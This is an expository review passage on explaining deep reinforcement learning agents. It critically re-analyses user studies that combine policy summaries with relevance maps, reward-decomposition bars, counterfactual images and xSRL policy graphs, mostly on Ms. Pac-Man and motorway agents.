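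Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) raise a different problem in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. Nobody knows how a trained network really works, so there is nothing to compare a relevance map with. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but missed how the chip was organised. A close relative of that chip runs the Atari 2600, so Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole console as a differentiable program whose every step is known. Their two versions match the standard emulator exactly on 64 games, in both memory and pixels.

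Gradients need smooth functions, while a console works in discrete steps. Maier and colleagues get round this by rewriting the steps. Reading the byte at address a, for example, becomes a sum over the whole memory:

value = Σᵢ 1[i = a] rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the byte at address i. The sum equals the byte at address a, so the console runs exactly as before. The sum also has a derivative, which is 1 with respect to that byte and 0 with respect to all the others. One can therefore use a gradient map to look for the byte of a game's program that a pixel depends on, and compare the result with the known mechanism.

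So far, the researchers have demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen, but have not tested any map of an agent. Some steps, such as branches in a program, need a smooth substitute to provide gradients, and those gradients depend on how sharp the researchers make the substitute. If a map disagreed with the mechanism, the error could therefore be in either the map or the substitute. A method that works on a console might also fail on a DQN, which stores what it has learned in a very different form.

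A more modest option is to plant a known cue in an agent's input and check whether the maps highlight it. Maier and colleagues note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, using this method. The test has a clear right answer and uses a real agent, but a planted cue is probably easier to detect than most of what an agent learns without help.

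## What viewers learned from summaries with relevance maps

An accurate joint explanation can still teach viewers nothing, so researchers also have to test it on people. Huber and colleagues did so with their three Ms. Pac-Man agents, in what they believe was the first user study of combined local and global explanations for reinforcement learning. They varied both which states the summaries showed and whether they included relevance maps, so they could compare the two effects.

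### Four groups and two tasks

The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the US, the UK and Canada. The journal article reports 133 participants, and the preprint by Huber and colleagues reports 134. Both versions mention 402 answers to each written question, which is three answers each from 134 people. Each participant was assigned to one of four groups of 33 or 34, at random according to Huber. Two groups saw summaries of randomly drawn states, one with relevance maps and one without. The other two saw summaries of states selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, again one with maps and one without.

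All participants read the rules of the game, played it, and had to pass a quiz before continuing. A second quiz covered the video summaries and, for the groups that saw maps, the maps. Colour-blind people could not take part because the maps appear as green highlighting. Participants earned $4 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

In the first task, viewers watched a summary of one agent, described its strategy in their own words, and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to the agent. The options were Pac-Man, power pills, ordinary pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They did this for all three agents. Huber and colleagues call this a retrospection task and use it to study people's mental models of an agent.

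In the second task, participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They did this for each of the three pairs of agents. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score in its recording, and a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Huber and colleagues use this task to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do.

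Participants could skip the videos, and the researchers used this to detect inattentive participants. They added one to a person's count for each pause and each video watched to the end, and subtracted one for each video the person never started. They excluded anyone whose count was lower than the number of videos in the task, which removed five people from the first task and eleven from the second. The rule is fairly lenient. With three videos, someone could skip one and still pass by pausing each of the other two once and watching both to the end.

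### Scoring the answers

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study started. Participants earned one point for each ticked object that was part of the agent's specific goal or was its source of information. They lost half a point for each one that affected the reward but that the agent did not focus on, and a full point for each one unrelated to the reward. Ticking more than three objects gave a score of zero. For the power pill agent, Pac-Man and the power pills were each worth one point and every other object was worth −1, so ticking three objects at random would average −1. A participant's final score was the total for the three agents.

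An independent coder identified 67 concepts in the written descriptions, which the researchers merged into 16 groups. Each group earned a point, lost a point or counted as neutral, depending on the agent. Suppose someone wrote that an agent eats ordinary pills, avoids ghosts and ignores blue ghosts. For the fear-ghosts agent, the first statement is neutral, the second is right and the third is wrong, for a total of 0. For the regular agent, the same description seems to score −2, because avoiding ghosts is not among its correct or neutral answers. That is harsh, since Huber and colleagues point out that the other agents also learn to fear ghosts, because being eaten means losing future rewards.

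Both keys also give a point for ticking Pac-Man for every agent, because the researchers regard his position as the agents' main source of information. A person who ticked only Pac-Man for each of the three agents, without watching the videos, would score 3, which is more than any of the four groups averaged. The object score is therefore a poor measure of whether people could tell the agents apart, although it can still show differences between the groups.

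### Results

The article reports some comparison results as the number of correct choices out of three and others as shares. The table shows them all as percentages.

| States shown | Correct comparisons | Object selection | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.5 | – |
| Random, with maps | 65% | 0.73 | – |
| Selected | 70% | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| Selected, with maps | 71% | 2.55 | 2.13 |

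Huber and colleagues report exact description scores only for the two groups that saw selected states, but their chart shows lower scores for the other two groups.

Selecting the states had the clearer effect. Among people who saw no maps, selection raised correct comparisons from 54% to 70% (p = 0.014) and the object score from 1.5 to 2.5 (p = 0.008). The 95% confidence interval for the group with random states and no maps runs from 45% to 64%, so these participants may have been guessing. Among people who saw maps, selection raised the object score from 0.73 to 2.55 (p = 0.00003), but the rise in correct comparisons from 65% to 71% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

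These p-values come from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other. The corresponding effect size is

r = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

For the object scores, r was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. Counting ties as half a win, the person who saw selected states scored higher than the person who did not in 67% of pairs without maps and 79% with them.

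Adding maps made no statistically significant difference to any measure. With selected states, correct comparisons and object scores hardly changed. Huber and colleagues describe two benefits as marginally significant: more correct comparisons with random states (p = 0.062) and better written descriptions with selected states (p = 0.088). With random states, however, the object score fell by about half when maps were added (reported p = 0.965).

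### One-sided tests

Scores were 0.77 points lower with the maps, a drop about three quarters as large as the gain from selecting states without maps. The p-value was still 0.965 because the tests were one-sided. They measured only evidence that the maps improved the score, so a drop of any size would count as a failure to improve. The headings in the results table give a direction for every test, such as selected states scoring higher than random ones. The p-value for the largest effect also matches a one-sided test. The published test statistic and about 32 people per group give a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.00003, as in the article, while a two-sided test would give about twice that.

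For the object score with random states, a one-sided test for harm would give a p-value of about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07. The two marginal benefits have two-sided p-values of about 0.12 and 0.18. The study therefore contains somewhat stronger evidence that maps did harm in the first case than that they helped in either of the others. Huber and colleagues write only that the maps did not help people identify the most important objects.

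The evidence is still weak, because the confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the true effect of the maps with random states could be anything from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 0.05. The study also doesn't establish that maps are harmful only with random states, because the difference between the two map effects (−0.77 and +0.05) could be due to chance.

If the harm is real, it may be because random clips often show Pac-Man in a quiet corridor, with green highlighting that also covers the pills around him. A viewer might conclude that ordinary pills matter to the agent, and so lose a point on the power pill agent. Comparing which objects each group ticked could test this.

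The researchers ran 17 tests without correcting for their number. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 tests will be significant when there are no real effects. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003 here. Only one result meets this threshold, the higher object score for selected states among people who saw maps. That difference is so large partly because the group with random states and maps scored so low.

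The evidence for selecting states is still stronger than this suggests. All eight tests of selection favoured it, five of them at the 0.05 level, and Amir and Amir had already found a similar benefit with simpler agents. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on SySLLM's written summaries, treats HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos as a standard benchmark. The nine tests of maps were mixed, with three leaning towards a benefit, five leaning the other way, and one almost exactly even.

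Four of those five concern satisfaction (the other is the object score with random states). After each task, participants rated statements about the videos on a five-point scale. For the retrospection task, average satisfaction without maps was 3.17 with random states and 3.63 with selected ones. With maps, the averages were slightly lower, at 3.12 and 3.52. But the questionnaires differed slightly. People without maps rated the usefulness of the videos, while people with maps rated the gameplay and the green highlighting separately. Someone who rated the highlighting 2 and the other four statements 4 would average 3.6 instead of 4, even if the maps had not made the rest of the video any worse.

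The small groups also limit what we can conclude where maps hardly changed the results. With selected states, participants got 70% of comparisons right without maps and 71% with them, but the published intervals are compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 15, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Goals and sources of information

The written descriptions suggest that people learned different things from the clips and the maps. Participants who saw clips selected by Q-value identified the agent's specific goal more often than those who saw random clips, in their descriptions and in the objects they ticked. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" Q-values depend on the reward, so clips selected this way probably show the agent near its goals more often than random clips do.

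Participants who saw maps wrote more often that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, which accounts for most of the rise in the description score from 1.50 to 2.13. Participants without maps also knew that Pac-Man was important, presumably because he matters to any player, but they didn't identify him as the agent's main source of information. The effect was weaker for the objects participants ticked, where a tick for Pac-Man doesn't show why the participant chose him. Huber and colleagues conclude that clips and maps complement each other, since clips show what the agent is trying to do and maps show what information it uses.

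The second half of this conclusion has a problem. The answer key gives a point for saying that the agent focuses on Pac-Man, and it is hard to see what the researchers could have based this on other than the agents' relevance maps. If so, participants earned the point by correctly reading a green patch. This shows that people can understand what a map displays, but not that they learned something true about the agent. With the less selective z⁺ maps, both the participants' descriptions and the answer key might have been different.

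Huber and colleagues also compare their result with an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, in which participants described an agent's strategy and maps had a similar marginal benefit (p = 0.086). Together, the two weak results are somewhat more convincing than either alone. Anderson and colleagues picked their states by hand, which may explain why Huber and colleagues saw better descriptions with selected states but poor results when they put maps on random ones. In the earlier study, reward decomposition helped significantly, with or without maps.

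### Why the maps helped so little

Many participants may not have used the maps. When they justified their answers, most people in the map groups referred only to the gameplay. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the retrospection task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. The maps seemed to help most in the comparison task, where people mentioned them least, which casts some doubt on the apparent rise from 54% to 65% in correct comparisons. Huber and colleagues suspect that viewers of selected states needed the maps less because the clips were already informative.

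The researchers' first explanation is that the maps were shown on video. Earlier studies mostly put maps on still images, while these participants had to follow a changing patch of green in a moving game. One participant complained that "it needed to be bigger or more prominent". The researchers had tried to make the maps easier to follow by keeping them sparse, making transitions gradual and letting participants pause the video, but this was evidently not enough.

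Motion can't be the whole explanation, because maps on videos have helped viewers in another study. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to rely on hint pixels planted in the image. After watching videos of that agent without maps, 67.7% of the students said it mainly used the ball, but after watching the same videos with maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. There was no separate control group, and a second viewing may have helped a little, but it would hardly have revealed the hint pixels by itself. The task was also much easier than the Ms. Pac-Man one, because the map showed an unusual cue that only one of the agents used, whereas the maps of all three Ms. Pac-Man agents centred on Pac-Man.

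A second explanation is that people didn't know how to interpret the maps. In pilot studies, relevance was spread over many areas when an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some viewers thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information. Someone who reasons this way will use the map to pick the worse agent. One participant in the main study couldn't decide whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area. With an image classifier, a viewer only has to recognise the highlighted object, but with a game-playing agent they also have to work out how that object affects a strategy over many moves.

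If unfamiliarity is the problem, people who know more about AI should benefit more from the maps. Nineteen participants said they had taken an AI course or did AI research, and 17 of them remained in the comparison task. With maps, the four who saw random states were right in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the four who saw selected states were right in 10 of 12. The five who saw selected states without maps were right in 8 of 15. These results fit the explanation, but in a group of four, one different answer changes the result by 8 percentage points. Huber and colleagues had not planned this analysis and didn't test the difference. In the retrospection task, the experts' scores were similar to everyone else's.

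The maps may also have lacked information people needed, which better training for viewers would not fix. The sanity checks indicated that LRP-argmax maps barely distinguish between actions, and other studies have found that people prefer explanations specific to one decision.

### Different goals, similar maps

The study's design may have put the maps at a disadvantage too. Because nobody knows exactly how a network reaches its decisions, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different rewards and checked whether people could tell the difference. The researchers therefore knew each agent's goal, but not which inputs it used. An agent trained to eat power pills may reach them without relying much on the pills themselves as input, for instance by learning which route to take from Pac-Man's current position. The results suggest that this happened, since the maps did not help people tell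 the agents' goals apart.

Even a perfectly faithful and readable map could therefore have failed to help viewers with the object selection task. Huber and colleagues suggest creating agents that differ in something other than their goals. For example, researchers could train two agents with the same reward but hide the ghosts from one, then ask viewers which agent can see them. The researchers would know the correct answer for certain, and it would concern the kind of information that maps are supposed to provide. The test using the Breakout agent with the hint pixels came close to this design, which may be why the students did so well.

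The study covers one game, one way of selecting states and one kind of relevance map. Huber and colleagues think viewers would have the same difficulties with other kinds of map, because the complaints were mainly about the presentation. They planned to add text to help viewers interpret the highlighting. Huber later suggested that the results may also have been disappointing because maps made after training don't always faithfully reflect how the agent decides. The follow-up study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the summaries but replaced the maps with an explanation built into the agent.

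## Other local explanations in place of relevance maps

Relevance maps added little to the summaries in the 134-person study. This may be because of the maps themselves, or because people struggle to use any explanation of single decisions in addition to a summary. Researchers have since replaced the maps with other local explanations, mainly bar charts of expected rewards and altered screens on which the agent would act differently.

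### Reward decomposition

An agent trained with reward decomposition chooses the action with the highest total of its separate Q-values, one for each source of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The explanation is a chart with one bar per source. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction and the agent has these estimates:

| Source of reward | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | 12 | 20 | −8 |
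| Blue ghosts | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Dying | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | +10 |

The agent goes left because the extra 25 points it expects from blue ghosts outweigh the 8 points of pills it gives up and the 7 points of added risk. A relevance map could highlight the ghosts without showing whether they made going left more or less attractive, but the bars don't show which ghost mattered or where it was.

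The bars are faithful to the agent's choice, but they may be poor predictions of what happens next. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues update the estimate for each source individually. If each estimate also assumes the best next move for its own source, the bars can show rewards from futures that can't all happen. Suppose one corridor leads to pills worth 10 points, the other leads to a ghost worth 10, and Pac-Man can collect only one of these rewards. Just before the junction, both bars could show about 10.

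Splitting the reward doesn't have to make the agent worse. In a driving simulation, Septon and colleagues' agent with three separate estimates earned an average reward of 39, compared with 38 for an ordinary agent.

### Maps and bars in one experiment

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared maps and bars in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. None of the 124 participants, all from Oregon State University, had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, the agent had to attack one of four areas. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. One group saw only the game, and the other groups also saw maps, bars or both.

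The researchers made the maps by changing one property of an object, for instance turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measuring how much each bar changed. With five kinds of map, six sources of reward and four possible attacks, one decision could have as many as 120 maps.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations did significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and seeing maps had a marginal one. They conclude that only the combination significantly improved on no explanation. They report no test of whether both together were better than bars alone. The results also don't show that bars were better than maps, because one p-value can fall below 0.05 and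 another above it without the two effects differing much.

Eight participants pointed out an error in the agent's value estimates, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars showed large expected losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The error came from the training algorithm, SARSA, which learns values for an agent that sometimes acts at random. The estimates still included losses from random attacks on friends, although these attacks had stopped when training ended. The comparable evidence for maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so a split at least this uneven in their favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

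The participants also predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it. No group got better at this over the 14 decisions. In three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither the most. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the maps and the bars added separately, combined. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

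### Reward bars on selected states

Septon and colleagues used the map study's four-group design, with random or selected states, but replaced the maps with reward bars. Participants compared pairs of reward sources, such as pills and power pills, and judged which one the agent valued more or whether it valued both equally.

The Pac-Man study had 159 participants after screening and three agents: one preferred pills, one power pills and one blue ghosts. People who saw bars did better than people who saw either kind of summary alone, regardless of how the researchers had chosen the states for the bars (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons). A second study, with 127 participants, used a simulated motorway on which agents earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Bars also helped in that study, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018.

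Selecting the states helped participants who saw no bars in the Pac-Man study (p = 0.002) but not in the motorway study. The joint explanation, which shows bars on selected states, was not significantly better overall than bars on random states in either study. Septon and colleagues suggest that it did help in two cases where the agent's preferences were close. The table shows the share of correct answers.

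| Case | Random | Selected | Random, with bars | Selected, with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway agent with 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man agent that slightly prefers blue ghosts to pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. None of the Pac-Man groups did better than that. Selecting the states raised accuracy from well below that rate to just under it, which is weak evidence that people understood the agent. On the motorway, the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%).

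The advantage of the bars is also less impressive than it looks from the p-values, because participants had to rank the same quantities that the bars display. In the Pac-Man study, the chart showed only the action the agent chose, so a participant could often answer by finding the tallest bar without looking at the game. One wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". The researchers also determined the correct Pac-Man answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, and suggest this as a reason why selecting the states added so little. A task such as predicting the agent's move on a new screen would be a harder test.

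The groups also differed in format, since people with bars saw still images and people without them watched short videos. No group saw still images without bars, so the studies can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the format.

Even so, these results suggest that people can use a local explanation on top of a summary, since they did so when it answered the question they had been asked. It is less clear whether the local explanation also needs well-chosen states, because bars on random states worked about as well.

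Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, found more benefit from combining explanations. Their method, COViz, shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. It forces that action in a simulation, lets the agent continue for seven steps, and displays the result as a red car moving away from the real one. To choose states for a summary, the method compares the values of the two states in which these paths end:

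I(s) = |V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

If the agent values one end state at 40 and the other at 25, the importance is 15. If it changes lane and can return immediately without losing anything, the importance is close to zero. HIGHLIGHTS instead uses the Q-values at the moment of decision.

In two studies, participants ranked the preferences of motorway agents better with COViz and reward bars together than with either alone. The bars show the rewards the agent expected from each action, and COViz's paths show what each action led to. The task was again close to what the bars display, but that can't explain why adding the paths helped.

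### Counterfactual images

Reward bars require an agent with separate Q-values, but counterfactual images can explain an existing agent. The aim is to change a screen s as little as possible so that the agent takes a different action a′. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour, and the altered screen that makes him go straight no longer has a ghost in his way, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

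Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat this as translating an image from one category to another, much as existing programs turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Each category contains the screens on which the agent takes a particular action. A generator network G receives a screen and the desired action and produces a new screen. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real screens from generated ones and to predict the agent's action on each. The generator learns to make screens that pass as real and that the discriminator assigns to the desired action. A third requirement discourages unnecessary changes by translating the new screen back and comparing it with the original:

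L = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖

Here, a is the original action. If the generator removed a pill irrelevant to the decision, it would have no information about where to put the pill back, and L would rise.

The generator learns from the discriminator's imitation of the agent, which can disagree with the agent itself. When the researchers gave the generated Pac-Man screens to the agents, only 46% to 59% led to the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method. The test is also artificial. These agents normally see four successive frames, but the researchers gave them four copies of the same image, so nothing moved, which never happens for long in a real game.

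The older method comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021). Its counterfactual images helped people work out which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see the player's own laser cannon, so people could identify it by noticing that the cannon never changed in the images.

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with three Pac-Man agents, whose rewards favoured blue ghosts, power pills and staying alive, respectively. All participants saw five still images per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and labelled with the agent's action. Two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each image into its counterfactual, made with the new method for one group and the older method for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects as most important to the agent. They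 earned a point per agent if they chose the object that the agent's reward favoured and no other except Pac-Man, for a maximum of 3.

| Group | Participants | Average score | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 | – |

The new method was significantly better than no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and than the older method (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected the older method to mislead people, so they tested only whether it lowered scores (p = 0.953). Testing whether it raised scores would give a p-value of about 0.05, and a two-sided test about 0.09. The older method's apparent benefit is surprising, because its images usually fail to change the agent's action as intended. The images may still have helped by showing which objects changed, which could have been enough to direct people's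 attention to the right ones.

Excluding participants may have favoured the new method. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without counterfactuals, where the first criterion could not apply. Careless participants were therefore more likely to remain in the group without counterfactuals, which would make the difference between the groups look larger than it was.

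Participants also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score more points or survive longer, and neither kind of counterfactual helped them choose. Huber and colleagues point out that knowing an agent's strategy isn't enough for this. An aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and score more than an agent that survives longer, but many people assume that the longest-surviving agent will score the most. People who saw the older method's images were less satisfied than people who saw none (p = 0.004), and some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual errors.

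The benefit may not extend to counterfactuals about a series of actions. *ACTER* (2024) presents explanations of which earlier action an agent should have changed to avoid a failure, and what it should have done instead. In a study with 60 participants, these explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures any better than a version without the alternative action. Participants had to follow longer chains of events than in the Pac-Man study.

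### Comparing the three Pac-Man studies

Huber and colleagues compare their result with the two earlier Pac-Man studies and report that participants reached 37% of the maximum score with relevance maps, 50% with counterfactuals and 60% with reward bars. An average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, so the gap between counterfactuals and reward bars is smaller than they state.

The percentages also come from different tasks. In the map study, people could tick three objects and lost points for wrong ones. In the counterfactual study, someone who picked one or two of the six objects at random would earn the point about 10% of the time. In the study with bars, a guess was right a third of the time. A common correction for guessing is

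corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

This gives about 50% for counterfactuals and 40% for bars, which reverses their order. People don't guess completely at random, so these figures are no more reliable than the original ones, but they show how much the ranking depends on the scoring. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the studies, which differed in their agents, formats and years of recruitment.

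Huber, who worked on all three studies, recommends building explanations into an agent where possible rather than adding them after training. The studies are consistent with this but don't isolate the reason. The bars may have done well because they are part of the agent, because they matched the task, or because people saw them on still images. He also recommends still images over video. This is plausible, given how many people struggled with moving maps, but none of the three studies showed the same explanation in both formats. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) gives some reason for doubt. In that experiment, maps that scored whole objects helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves only as well as plain screenshots did.

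Huber also concludes that joint explanations matched or outperformed each kind alone on the objective tasks. For reward bars the result was a tie, since bars on random states did about as well. The counterfactual study showed that counterfactuals can add to a summary, but it did not test the reverse, because every group saw selected states.

### A graph of the policy with estimates of risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of the whole policy, whereas the joint explanations so far all start from selected states. *xSRL* builds on CAPS, an earlier program that groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states with a short English description, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to the next node.

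xSRL adds two estimates to each node, one for the reward the agent can expect from its task and one for the risk of violating a safety rule, such as hitting a wall. This resembles reward decomposition with two sources, but separate networks can learn the estimates after training, so the method also works for existing agents. However, such an agent doesn't use these numbers to choose its actions, so they lack the main advantage of reward bars. The estimate for a node B is an average over its n states:

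Q_risk(B, a) = (1/n) Σ Q_risk(s, a)

Averaging the risk across a node's states can hide a dangerous state, just as averaging can hide strategies in an attention profile. If nine states have a risk of 0.05 and one has a risk of 0.95, the node's average risk is 0.14.

Developers can also use the graph to attack the agent. They find the nodes with the highest risk, force the agent to take harmful actions there, and draw a second graph from the resulting behaviour. They can then add a shield. When an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the shield replaces it with an action from a separate safety policy. The new graph labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision. In a navigation task, forcing harmful actions at half of the high-risk states reduced an unprotected agent's safety by about 72%.

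The graphs are only moderately faithful. They predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions without attacks, 42.8% under attack, and between 31.7% and 34.3% for three agents with safety mechanisms. Shefin and colleagues write in their introduction that the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5%, but in their results the error is that low in only one of the five cases and ranges from 43.1% to 62.8% in the others.

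The user study divided 270 participants into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations (the local estimates, the CAPS graph or the full xSRL graph) for one of the three protected agents. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely, both with and without its safety mechanism.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agents |
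|---|---|---|
| Local estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues take this as confirming that the combination is best, but they report no significance test. With 90 people answering three questions each, the combination led to 209 correct answers out of 270 for protected agents, against 199 for the CAPS graph. Even if every answer were independent, a difference this large would be quite likely by chance. Nearly all of the difference seems to come from one agent. The published breakdown gives the CAPS graph 40.2% for that agent, but the figure would have to be about 67.8% to match the average in the table.

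Participants did no better with the xSRL graph than with the CAPS graph at judging which of two agents was safer, averaging 81% correct against 84%. Adding the graph to the local estimates therefore seems to have helped more than adding the estimates to the graph, which is the reverse of what Septon and colleagues found with reward bars. This may be because the studies asked different questions. A bar chart directly shows which reward an agent prefers, while a graph that runs from the start to the goal comes close to directly showing whether the agent will arrive safely.
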